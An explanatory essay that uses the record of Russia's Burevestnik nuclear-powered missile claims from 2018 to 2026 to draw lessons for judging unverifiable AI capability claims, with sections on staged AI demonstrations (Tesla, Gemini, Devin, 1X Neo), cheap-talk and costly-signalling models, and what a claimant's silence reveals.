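# Judging AI capability claims that cannot be checked: lessons from Russia's Burevestnik missile

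## What Russia claimed about the missile, and what is known now

Governments have long had to decide what to believe when a rival announces a new weapon without proof. They now face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because a company or a state can describe an AI system that nobody else can run. Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, is a good case to learn from. When President Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018, he offered almost nothing that anyone could check. More than eight years of leaks, accidents, satellite pictures and further announcements have since provided some of the missing information.

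A capability claim is a public statement that a weapon or an AI system can do a particular thing, and the claimant is the state, company or laboratory that makes it. Independent verification is a check by someone the claimant does not control, using evidence the claimant did not select.

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft that flies through the atmosphere on wings and an engine, often very low. A long-range ballistic missile instead climbs into space on a rocket and then falls towards its target. Russia says the Burevestnik (Russian for "storm petrel"; officially 9M730, or SSC-X-9 Skyfall to NATO) can carry a nuclear warhead. That would not be unusual, since both the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear warheads on cruise missiles during the Cold War.

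The new part of the Burevestnik is its engine. A normal cruise missile burns fuel and comes down when the fuel runs out. Russia says the Burevestnik draws its power from a small onboard reactor, so it could stay in the air for days and approach a target from any direction. The word "nuclear" applies to both the warhead and the engine, which makes the two easy to confuse, but the argument since 2018 has been about the engine.

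### March 2018: the speech

Putin made the claim on 1 March 2018, in his annual address to parliament. *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, presents the Kremlin's English transcript with commentary. Putin described a compact nuclear power unit that would fit inside a missile like Russia's X-101 or the American Tomahawk and give it a range dozens of times longer, "basically an unlimited range". He said that Russia had launched such a missile in late 2017 at its "Central training ground", and that in flight "the nuclear-powered engine reached its design capacity and provided the necessary propulsion".

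In his next sentence, which got less attention, Putin said that after the launch and the ground tests "we can begin developing a completely new type of weapon". So by the Kremlin's own account, Russia in March 2018 had completed a successful experiment but had not yet developed the weapon. The missile did not yet have a name. The audience saw a short launch clip and an animation, and the speech also covered a heavy ballistic missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, two hypersonic weapons and a laser.

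Independent experts had little to go on that day beyond a speech and a video. Pavel Podvig, who runs the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, at first doubted the reports and wondered whether something had gone wrong in translation, according to a story by the US public radio network NPR that WGBH carried. He then watched the speech on YouTube and found that Putin had said it. Edward Geist, a Russia specialist at the RAND Corporation, told NPR that his guess was "they're not bluffing, that they've flight-tested this thing", though he found this incredible. Geist did have a precedent to draw on, since American engineers had built and ground-tested a reactor for a similar missile before the United States dropped the project in 1964.

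Business Insider's *The US is reportedly already pushing back one of Putin's more ridiculous-sounding claims about his nukes* relayed a Fox News report from the day of the speech. It quoted US officials, who claimed to have more information, as saying that the weapon was not operational and that its test had failed. By that evening, the public had contradictory statements from the two governments about the same flight, and no data from either.

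### May 2018: the leaked test results

In May 2018, the US business channel CNBC, citing unnamed sources in US intelligence, reported that Russia had tested the missile four times between November 2017 and February 2018 and that it had crashed every time. The shortest flight lasted four seconds, and the longest lasted just over two minutes and covered 22 miles (about 35 kilometres), according to the summary in The Moscow Times' *Russia's New Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Failed in Tests, U.S. Media Report* (2018). CNBC's sources believed that the missile takes off on a gasoline-burning engine and then switches to the nuclear one.

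A missile built this way can leave the launcher, fly for two minutes and hit the sea without its reactor ever starting. CNBC reported in August that the reactor had apparently failed to start in the November test, and that Russia was preparing to search the Barents Sea for the missile it had lost there. CSIS's *Russia to Search for Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2018), a note by the Washington think tank's missile project, repeats both points and adds that nobody could say whether the wreck had leaked nuclear material. If CNBC's sources were right, Putin was correct that Russia had launched a missile in late 2017 but wrong that the reactor had propelled it.

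The sources were anonymous and worked for a rival government, and outsiders could not inspect their evidence any more than they could Putin's. American accounts also differed somewhat. The Washington Free Beacon, a partisan conservative outlet, cited Pentagon officials in *Pentagon: Russia Tested Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Twice* who described two flight tests. One of them said of the reactor, "Both times it didn't light". An NPR story that Michigan Public (2018) published in September reported that the missile launched in November flew for a few minutes before it crashed, and that there had been several other failures. The officials may have been counting different things, such as launches in one case and attempts in the other.

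Still, the missile failed in all of these accounts, and the leak, unlike the speech, included details that could turn out to be wrong. These were four tests, a span of months, a distance in miles and a naval search in the Barents Sea, which other countries could watch for. The obvious way for the Kremlin to reply was to release some flight data. Instead, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, advised people to "listen to Russian President Vladimir Putin and trust him", according to the Russian state agency Tass, as cited by The Washington Times (2018).

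A careful reader in the summer of 2018 would have concluded that the late-2017 test had probably not gone as Putin said. That reader would also have noticed that the leaked American intelligence described a real missile, which crews had launched several times in the Arctic.

### August 2019: the explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 there was an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea in northern Russia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2019), the Defence Ministry first said that two specialists had died, without naming them or their employer. Within days, Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, announced that the explosion had killed five of its employees. Rosatom said, in an AFP report on SpaceWar, that its staff had been supporting work on the "isotope power source" of a missile on a platform at sea when the missile's fuel caught fire and exploded,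 throwing several people into the water. Three others survived with burns and other injuries.

The death toll never became entirely clear. AFP could not establish whether the ministry's two dead were among Rosatom's five. The War Zone's *Evidence grows that Russians nuclear powered doomsday missile was what blew up* (2019) gave at least seven, the sum of the two announcements. Rosatom stood by its figure of five, which most later accounts use.

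The phrase "isotope power source" was odd because such terms normally refer to a device that turns the heat of radioactive decay into electricity. Some spacecraft use these devices, but they are much too weak to drive a cruise missile. According to The War Zone, however, the Russian side also acknowledged that the dead had been working on a system with a small nuclear reactor, and that their laboratory had links to the Burevestnik. Monitors in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had recorded a brief rise in radiation. Five days after the blast, US-based nuclear experts already suspected a test of the Burevestnik, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Russia's Mysterious Rocket Explosion So Far* (2019). The US Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* was more cautious, citing conflicting media reports and the shortage of official information.

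The identification has since become more definite. Six years later, Liang and Karamitsu (2025) wrote without qualification in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, published by the same association, that a Burevestnik prototype exploded.

The accident made it very hard to keep believing that the missile Russia had claimed in 2018 was only for show, since Russia had evidently put nuclear specialists next to dangerous hardware and they had died. But it gave no reason to think that the missile could fly.

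### 2021 to 2023: preparations, and a second claim of success

The next substantial public evidence came two years later. Lewis (2021), in *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, published radar satellite images of the launch site on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests the missile. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from the images that Russia had been getting ready for a test on 16 August 2021. A source briefed on the matter told CNN that US officials also knew of possible preparations. Outsiders could now see for themselves that the programme had survived the accident. But images taken before a launch cannot show how the missile flies, and the public knew no more about that than in 2018.

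In October 2023 Putin said that Russia had successfully tested the missile, but outsiders could not tell from his words whether it had flown for two minutes or two hours. Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that little was known about the missile and that many Western experts had been sceptical of it. They had good reason to be, because Putin had announced a success once before, and the only detailed public account of that test described a crash. But Russia had since had almost six years to fix the problem, and an engineering team that keeps testing for that long may well make progress.

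### October 2025: fourteen thousand kilometres

The third announcement was much more specific. On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin at a televised meeting that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres five days earlier. He said it had stayed up for about 15 hours on nuclear power and made vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, according to Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Those figures imply an average speed of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. The claimed distance is about 400 times the longest flight in the 2018 leak.

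Gerasimov prefaced the distance with the words "unlike in previous tests". Putin had claimed success in 2018 and again in 2023, but Russia's top general was now saying that no earlier flight had gone this far. Liang and Karamitsu therefore describe the October flight as the first long-range test that Russia has announced.

This time a foreign government confirmed part of Russia's account. According to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025), the head of Norway's military intelligence service, Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, confirmed to Reuters a day later that Russia had launched a Burevestnik from Novaya Zemlya, a location Moscow had not given. That is independent verification of the launch and its site, but his statement did not cover the distance, the duration or the reactor. Gerasimov is still the public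 source for the 14,000 kilometres and the 15 hours.

Technical work since then has made his account easier to believe. NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) describes an analysis by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who think they have worked out how the missile flies. If they are correct, the flight of 21 October 2025 was the first by a nuclear-powered aircraft. One analyst told NPR that the missile was "almost certainly a terrible idea" but "not an impossible idea".

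Even a fully successful test in October 2025 would not have given Russia a usable weapon. At the same meeting, Putin said the military still had to decide how to classify the missile, work out how to use it and start preparing the infrastructure for deployment. In May 2026 he said its development was in the "final stages", according to OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026).

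### Autumn 2026: testing continues

In late August 2026, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their test data, were at the Rogachevo airfield on Novaya Zemlya. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told the Russian investigative outlet The Insider that this might mean another Burevestnik test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). By 16 September testing was "in full swing", according to Nilsen's *Bombers carrying Kh-101 missiles flew off Northern Norway* (2026) in the Barents Observer, a Norwegian news site that covers the Arctic. Nilsen added that no information about any launch, successful or failed, had become public.

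An outsider in 2026 can follow activity around the test site almost week by week and still not know whether the missile works reliably or has repeated the long flight of 2025.

### How the sceptics of 2018 did

As far as anyone can now tell, the people who doubted Putin's account of the late-2017 test were right. The leaked results contradict that account, and Gerasimov's remark about previous tests fits the leak far better than it fits Putin's speech. But the programme was real, and it was a mistake to conclude from the failed test that the missile did not exist. Failed tests are normal in the early years of a development programme, and the evidence available at the time already indicated that Russia had more than an animation, because it had lost missiles in the Barents Sea.

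On the day of the speech, Geist correctly guessed that Russia had flight-tested the missile, and he did not say that the test had worked.

The answer to whether Russia can fly a cruise missile on nuclear power also depends on the date. A fairly confident no was justified in March 2018, but after October 2025 the better answer is something like "probably, at least once". The flight Putin described and the one Gerasimov described were nearly eight years apart. For most of that time, Putin's claim was false as a report of what Russia had done, though it was not a bad forecast of what Russia would do.

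### Some terms for AI

AI claims raise the same difficulty. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and much less from rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program works through enormous quantities of text, images or other data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, which engineers usually count in arithmetic operations or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of five hundred mathematics problems, with the score being the share that a model solves. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model and check a published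 score. Many companies keep the weights private but let customers send the model questions over the internet, which still allows a good deal of outside testing. When a company reports a score for a model it has not released at all, outsiders have only the company's word for it, which is roughly the position Podvig and Geist were in on the day of Putin's speech.

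## Stating the claim exactly and separating it from what was shown

When outsiders have only a claimant's word, they should start by writing down exactly what was claimed and splitting it into parts that could be true or false separately. Putin's announcement of March 2018 contained several claims, which have fared very differently since. Someone who asks only whether the Burevestnik is "real" will conclude that it is, because people died in an accident while working on it, and may then also accept that its range is unlimited, which the accident does not support.

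Summaries are a poor starting point because they can change the claim. In the Kremlin's text of the speech, Putin said the nuclear engine worked "during its flight", and WGBH carried that sentence the same day. TWZ's *Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Long-Range Test Claimed By Russia* (2025), an article on the military news site formerly called The War Zone, reports only that Putin suggested propulsion tests had occurred, without indicating whether they were in the air or on the ground. The leaked reports of a crash contradict Putin's sentence but not TWZ's weaker version of it.

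### Six claims in one announcement

A brief on the missile from the Hertie School in Berlin highlights the boldest claims in the 2018 announcement: "unlimited range", an unpredictable path, and immunity to missile defences. More modest claims underlie these, namely that Russia has such a programme, that it launched a missile, and that the reactor powered it. A listener could also easily assume the weapon was ready for service.

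| Claim | Support in March 2018 | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia has a programme to build the missile | Putin's speech and a few seconds of film | The fatal accident of 2019; a launch complex on Novaya Zemlya; repeated test preparations there |
| Russia has launched a missile | The film; US officials who said that a test had failed | US intelligence counts of launches; Norway's confirmation of the October 2025 launch |
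| The reactor drove the missile in flight | Putin's word | For 2017, leaks that contradict Putin; for 2025, Gerasimov's word and a vague Norwegian statement |
| Its range is practically unlimited | Putin's word and an animation | Gerasimov's figure of 14,000 km |
| Defences cannot stop it | Putin's word and an animation | Gerasimov's word that it manoeuvred in flight |
| It is ready for service | Nothing, and Putin did not claim it | A probable deployment site; Putin still describes the missile as unfinished |

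Some of these claims depend on others. A missile has to be launched before it can fly on its reactor, so proof of nuclear-powered flight would also prove a launch. But a launch could be proven without showing what powered the missile. The announcement as a whole cannot be more probable than its least probable claim.

The same evidence can also support one claim and weaken another. *Military Application of Nuclear Propulsion* (2019), a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that US intelligence had detected 13 tests by January 2019, and that 11 of them ended in a crash just after launch. Each crash seemed to happen when the missile should have switched from its starting engine to the reactor. The tests are strong evidence that Russia was launching missiles, but they are also evidence that the reactor had not driven one very far by then.

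Norway's confirmation of the October 2025 launch is also easy to overstate. The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) gives Gerasimov's figures and then says that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the test flight, which readers could mistake for confirmation of the figures. Hecla and Kemp's *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) quotes the Norwegians only as saying that the flight was "significantly longer than before". Even a half-hour flight would fit that description, given the two minutes reported in the 2018 leak. If an outsider had measured the full 14,000 kilometres, that would also nearly settle whether the missile flew on nuclear power, because a missile this small could hardly carry enough ordinary fuel to go that far.

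Hecla and Kemp, two MIT researchers, assume that the missile gets most of its power from a reactor and then calculate what sort of reactor could do this. Because their study starts from that assumption, its result makes nuclear flight more plausible but cannot confirm that the flight took place. NPR kept the result conditional when it reported the study, but Newdick (2026), in *Here Is How Russia's Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works*, wrote that the researchers "agree" the October test was a success, which can be misread as a second source for Gerasimov's account.

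Nobody has shown the range to be unlimited. Fourteen thousand kilometres is very far but finite, and Gerasimov's remark that it was not the limit is also only a claim. William Alberque, formerly of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Newdick that the inside of the missile degrades while the reactor runs, which casts doubt on "unlimited". Alberque also thinks the missile would be easy to track, because it leaks radiation, and easy to shoot down, because it is slow and not stealthy. If he is right, the engine that provides the range also weakens the claim about defences. One of the two claims could be true without the other.

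As for readiness, some physical evidence suggests that Russia plans to deploy the missile. In Arms Control Wonk's podcast episode *Busting the Burevestnik* (2024), Decker Eveleth of the CNA Corporation, a US research organisation, explains how he used satellite images to find what appears to be the deployment site, near a nuclear warhead store about 300 miles north of Moscow. A government that builds a missile base presumably expects to deploy missiles there, but it can start construction years before the missile works.

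### Twelve seconds of film

Hecla and Kemp give timings for the launch footage of March 2018, using a defence ministry clip that was online by late that month. The first two seconds show the launch in close-up, seconds 4 to 12 show a launch from farther away, and seconds 12 to 14 show the missile in flight. These shots total about twelve seconds, two of which show the missile flying after the launch.

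These shots appear to show a real launch of a real object. Hecla and Kemp built a three-dimensional model of the missile from other ministry footage, laid it over the flight shot to check it, and used both to work out a single consistent shape. Both videos came from the ministry, so this is a check on consistency, not independent verification. The American leakers, who had no reason to flatter Russia, also described launches in that period.

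The twelve seconds of film never show the missile flying without rockets, so they do not show that its nuclear engine works. Hecla and Kemp examined the launch shots frame by frame and found that a single solid-fuel rocket at the tail pushes the missile out of its canister. By the flight shot, that rocket is gone and two other solid-fuel boosters are burning. Hecla and Kemp offer two explanations. The boosters may carry the missile a safe distance from the launch site while the reactor starts up, or they may be replacing a reactor that was not on board, so that engineers could test the airframe. The film fits both equally well.

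Even lengthy footage of the missile flying with no rocket flame would not have shown that a reactor powered it. An ordinary jet engine takes in air, heats it by burning fuel and pushes it out of the back. In the design that Hecla and Kemp consider most likely, a reactor heats the air and the rest of the engine is much the same. The two would be hard to tell apart in video from a chase plane.

The clip is also too short to show much about range. Hecla and Kemp estimate from disturbances in the booster exhaust that the missile was flying at about 0.79 times the speed of sound, or roughly 260 metres a second. At that speed, it would have covered about half a kilometre in the two seconds of flight footage. Range is speed multiplied by time in the air, and the footage gives almost no evidence of how long the missile could stay in the air.

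So the claims that alarmed people most rested on the animation. DW's *Russia's 'invincible' weapon?* (2019) describes the animated missile flying over oceans, avoiding air defences, rounding Cape Horn and hitting Hawaii. Measured on a globe, a route from Russia's Arctic coast round Cape Horn to Hawaii is roughly 28,000 kilometres, twice the distance Gerasimov claimed seven years after the animation was shown. The animators could have drawn a route of any length, so the one they drew is not evidence of the missile's range.

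A claimant can also disown what an animation appears to show. Another animation from the same speech, for the Sarmat ballistic missile, showed warheads descending on what looked very much like Florida. When the Fox News interviewer Chris Wallace asked Putin about it later in 2018, Putin objected that it had never been captioned "Florida", according to TWZ's *Russia Releases Videos Offering An Unprecedented Look At Its Six New Super Weapons*.

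### The assembly hall

On 19 July 2018 the defence ministry released more footage, this time showing hardware. PISM says it was filmed in an assembly building of the arms maker Novator and shows at least four missiles, "or at least mock-ups of them". The missiles were in launch canisters or under tarpaulins, and censors had blurred some of what remained visible, as TWZ noted.

The footage still contained useful information, including some that the ministry probably did not mean to release. Hecla and Kemp recognised a workbench, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck in the hall, and used the manufacturers' dimensions for them to set the scale. They estimated that the missile was about 9.5 metres long with a wingspan of about 5.6 metres, and that its shape suited flight below the speed of sound. These findings assume that the objects displayed as missiles matched the real one in size and shape.

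Several missile bodies in a hall are decent evidence that a programme exists, and they are more expensive to fake than an animation, but they are no evidence that the missile has a reactor. Hecla and Kemp judge that the hall was not suitable for nuclear work, so the reactor would have to be installed somewhere else. They think it goes in through a cavity on top of the missile, although others have taken the cavity for an air intake.

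The ministry claimed less in its statement that day than its pictures suggested. An official said that ground tests were continuing and that preparations were under way for "experimental flight tests of the improved missile", according to TWZ, which cited the state news agency TASS. Launchers were still being designed. The ministry was thus describing a missile under revision, four and a half months after Putin had said publicly that the engine worked in flight.

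These pictures were still circulating years later. When Russia announced the 14,000-kilometre flight in October 2025, Fiorenza's report for the defence publisher Janes, *Russia tests Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile*, used frames that the caption attributed to an earlier test. The Aviationist (2025) likewise linked a clip then in circulation, with a slanted launch and a view from a chase plane's cockpit, to the 2018 footage. Readers who missed these notes could easily think they were seeing the 2025 flight. In June 2026, Hecla and Kemp still had only four ministry clips to work from: the three short shots in the first video and the factory scenes in the second.

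### The same exercise for an AI claim

Suppose that a company announces that its unreleased model broke into a well-defended computer network by itself. The announcement is one sentence long, but it invites the audience to believe at least six things:

1. The break-in happened. The owner of the network could confirm this, if the company says who the owner is.
2. The model did it without human help. Staff may have picked the target, supplied a password or steered the model away from dead ends, and outsiders would need the complete logs to find out.
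3. The model can do it again, on the same network and on similar ones.
4. It does so at a tolerable cost and failure rate.
5. It works outside the test. A practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, and a real one usually does.
6. It changes the balance of power between attackers and defenders, or between countries.

Repetition and failure rates deserve more attention for AI than for missiles, because an AI company can run a model three hundred times overnight and publish only the best result, which Russia cannot do with Burevestnik launches. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three hundred is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The company could then truthfully report that its model had broken into the network. If each attempt costs $200, the average cost of a success is $20,000, and somebody also has to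 find the successes among the many failures. That may be well worth it for a spy agency but not for a small firm. Without the number of attempts, an outsider cannot tell whether a model succeeds nearly always or one time in a hundred.

The claim about the balance of power needs its own evidence, even if the earlier claims are true. On the day of Putin's speech, James Acton, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that Russia could already reduce the United States to "a pile of radioactive soot" without any of the new weapons. Even a Burevestnik that worked perfectly would therefore add less than its novelty suggested. Similarly, an AI model that can break into networks may change little if defenders first use a similar model to find and fix the vulnerabilities.

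### Demonstrations that companies staged or edited

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself through Californian streets and then parking. The opening text said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". In January 2023 Reuters reported testimony about the video from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had followed a predetermined route using three-dimensional mapping, that drivers had taken control during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while Tesla was trying to film it parking itself. He also said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build and did not accurately show what customers could use in 2016. The car did drive the route on film, but viewers had no way to learn about the preparation or the failed runs until they came out through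 a court case more than six years later.

Google's case came to light within days. In December 2023 it introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a person draws, gestures and chats while Gemini seems to watch and answer aloud at once. In a note under the video, Google said it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention that the spoken conversation had never happened. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. In one scene Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from hand movements alone. In the real exchange, which Google published on its developer blog, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game.

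Google maintained that the answers were genuine, though shortened. In terms of the list above, the result would then be real, but the video left out the help of a person, who had chosen the frames and written the hint. The video was also a fair forecast, since in May 2024 Google demonstrated an assistant, Project Astra, that did talk about live video. This time Google specified that it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time.

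The start-up Cognition presented Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. One of its videos appeared to show Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The following month Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video step by step with the job advertisement and the code, both of which were public. The client had asked for instructions on how to run some existing software on a rented server, but Devin had done something else. Some of the errors Devin fixed in the video were in code it had written itself. Brown did the work in a little over half an hour, while the timestamps in the video spanned many hours.

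A single job, even one done properly, would have been little evidence of how often Devin fails. In January 2025, three members of the research lab Answer.AI published the results of a month of using the commercial version. Devin failed 14 of the 20 tasks they gave it and completed 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. Those figures apply to Devin as it was then and to tasks they chose, but they give some indication of its failure rate, which Cognition's video could not.

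The hidden part of a demonstration can also be a human operator. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it and reported that a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset had controlled everything Neo did for her. 1X was open about this and said remote operators would help with chores the robot had not yet learned. The demonstration was good evidence that Neo's arms and hands could do housework, but it had no bearing on whether the software could control them to do it.

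### Questions to ask of any demonstration

- What did the claimant say, in the original words, and which part of it does the demonstration bear on?
- Which parts are film and which are animation, and when did someone shoot the film?
- Is it a single take at normal speed? If not, what did the editors cut?
- Who chose the task, and had the developers practised on it?
- What did people do, on camera and off it, including typing hints and discarding bad answers?
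- How many attempts did the claimant make, and what happened in the others?
- Can an outsider get at any of the raw material, such as the code, the prompts or the job advertisement?
- If the claim were false, what would look different? For the Burevestnik's launch film the answer is nothing, since a missile with no reactor on board would leave its canister in just the same way.

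## Weighing who gains from being believed

A statement, like Russia's launch film, can be weak evidence. If a government or company would make a claim whether or not it was true, outsiders learn nothing about its truth from hearing it. So an analyst has to work out what the claimant gains if people believe the claim, and what it loses if the claim proves false.

A motive to exaggerate is not evidence that a claim is false, though people often treat it that way. A state with a working missile has as much reason to say it works as a state with a broken one. The motive is only a reason to give the state's word little weight and rely instead on how likely the claim was before anyone made it.

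### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can still learn from such a statement. In the model, a sender has private information and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The receiver generally does better when their interests are closer.

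Suppose a lab knows how capable its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and customers consider every value equally likely. The lab would like customers to believe a figure 10 points too high, but no higher, because badly disappointed customers leave. Customers can't rely on an exact figure from this lab, because if they subtracted the 10 points they expect it to add, it would add more. A rougher statement can be credible. Suppose the lab calls anything below 30 "modest" and anything above 30 "strong". Customers who hear "modest" assume 15, the middle of that range, and customers who hear "strong" assume 65. A lab at exactly 30 would like them to believe 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, so either word serves it equally well. At any other value, the accurate word brings customers' belief closer to what the lab wants, so the lab has no reason to use the wrong one.

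If the lab wants to mislead customers by only 2 points, up to five such grades can work. At 25 points or more, none do, and customers should ignore the lab's claim. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, but its talk is no better than "babbling" when their interests are directly opposed.

We also learn nothing from what a claimant says if it only wants to look as strong as possible, because it would make the most impressive claim whatever the truth was. Putin is close to that position when he describes a nuclear weapon to the United States. Both governments want to avoid starting a war by mistake, but that gives Putin little reason to admit that a reactor failed to start.

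### Costly signals and indices

Claims are more informative when a false one costs more to make than a true one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 analysed signals whose cost depends on the quality of what the sender is selling. Spence's example was education. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can infer something about ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

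A warranty works on a similar principle. Suppose a company promises to pay customers $50 whenever its AI tool fails at a task. The promise costs the company an average of $1 a task if the tool fails 2% of the time, and $20 if it fails 40% of the time. If the promise lets the company charge $10 more per task, it makes money only if the tool is the reliable one. This works only if customers can find out whether the tool failed. Nobody outside Russia can inspect a Burevestnik flight afterwards, so Moscow can't offer an equivalent of a warranty.

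Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought the idea into international relations and described two ways for leaders to show that they mean a threat. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops, or tie their hands by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they dropped it. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because the troops cost money and also make victory more likely, and leaders in his model can bluff.

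Quek adds two more types. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. The sender pays reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word. Quek tested all four types in experiments. Three made the sender more credible than a free statement did only when the cost was large, but reducible costs helped even when they were small.

These signals were designed to show intentions, such as whether a government will fight. A 2023 brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four types to AI, and most of its examples also concern intentions, such as a public commitment to test models or a system that accounts for how data centres use their chips. A lab can keep promises like these without having an impressive model. A signal supports a capability claim only if a lab without the capability could not or would not send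 it.

To be credible, a signal must also require the sender to give up a lot compared with what it could gain from being believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They conclude that ordinary signals are weak here, because an aggressive government might gain so much from such a system that it would willingly make the sacrifices needed to look peaceful until it had one.

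The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, he separated signals, which an actor can easily send and fake at will, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. Putin's speech was a signal, while the rise in radiation that monitors recorded in Severodvinsk in 2019 was an index, because it came from the accident and nobody at the test site wanted to send it. Jervis also examined how states manipulate indices, so a claimant that knows what outsiders are watching may still try to manipulate what they see.

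### What to make of silence

Claimants often say they have proof but cannot show it. Whether that should count against them depends mainly on what they would have to give up to show it.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a claimant can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. These models began with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Using the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose that every value is equally likely, and that each lab wants to look as capable as possible and can prove its exact level for free.

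At first, outsiders assume that a silent lab is average, at 50, so every lab above 50 gains by proving its level. Once they do, the silent labs lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so every lab above 25 gains by proving its level too. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and keeps falling towards zero. In the end only labs with nothing to show stay silent, so outsiders are right to assume the worst about them.

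Now suppose a lab loses *c* points by proving its level. Let *t* be the level at which a lab is indifferent between proving its level and staying silent. All labs below *t* stay silent, so their average level is *t*/2. A lab at *t* ends up with *t* − *c* points if it proves its level and *t*/2 if it stays silent. Setting the two equal gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of proof | Labs that stay silent | Average level of the silent labs |
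|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | All of them | 50 |

If the cost is 40, a silent lab could be almost anywhere from useless to very good, and if it is 50, we learn nothing from the lab's silence.

Some AI claims are much riskier to prove than others. A lab that says its model has proved a theorem can publish the proof, which usually gives away little about how it built the model, so outsiders should be suspicious if it refuses. A lab that says its model can break into a widely used operating system may have to reveal the weakness to prove it, and criminals could then use it, so a refusal is much less suspicious. The same is true of a lab whose proof would expose a valuable training method.

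The model assumes that outsiders know how much the claimant would lose by proving its claim. In practice they usually rely on the claimant to tell them, and a claimant can say "we can't show you for security reasons" whether or not it is true. The model also assumes that the claimant wants to look strong. A lab that wanted to look weak would have trouble proving that it was weak under any conditions, because demonstrating a poor model does not show that the lab has no better one.

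A long report can be accurate on every page and still leave out an unflattering result. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights an admission by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". If a report omits a result that would have been easy to include, such as the number of attempts behind a success, readers should ask why.

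### Russia's reasons to be believed

Podvig thinks Russia presented its new weapons in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence. In an explainer that The Moscow Times published after the October 2025 flight, he says the Russian leadership saw those defences as an attempt to take away Russia's ability to retaliate. He describes the Burevestnik's mission as letting the president say that "we have systems that simply aren't affected by your missile defense".

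If Podvig is right, the missile can serve much of its purpose even if it flies poorly, as long as American planners cannot rule it out. He also sees little practical use for it as a weapon, so more of its value depends on what people believe about it, which strengthens the motive to exaggerate. Putin also had an audience at home when he gave the speech, 17 days before a presidential election.

All this is a good reason to give Putin's description of the late-2017 flight almost no weight, but not to think that there was no missile. Even Podvig, who is as clear as anyone about the motive, told The Moscow Times that the weapon's main feature is "apparently a nuclear-powered engine".

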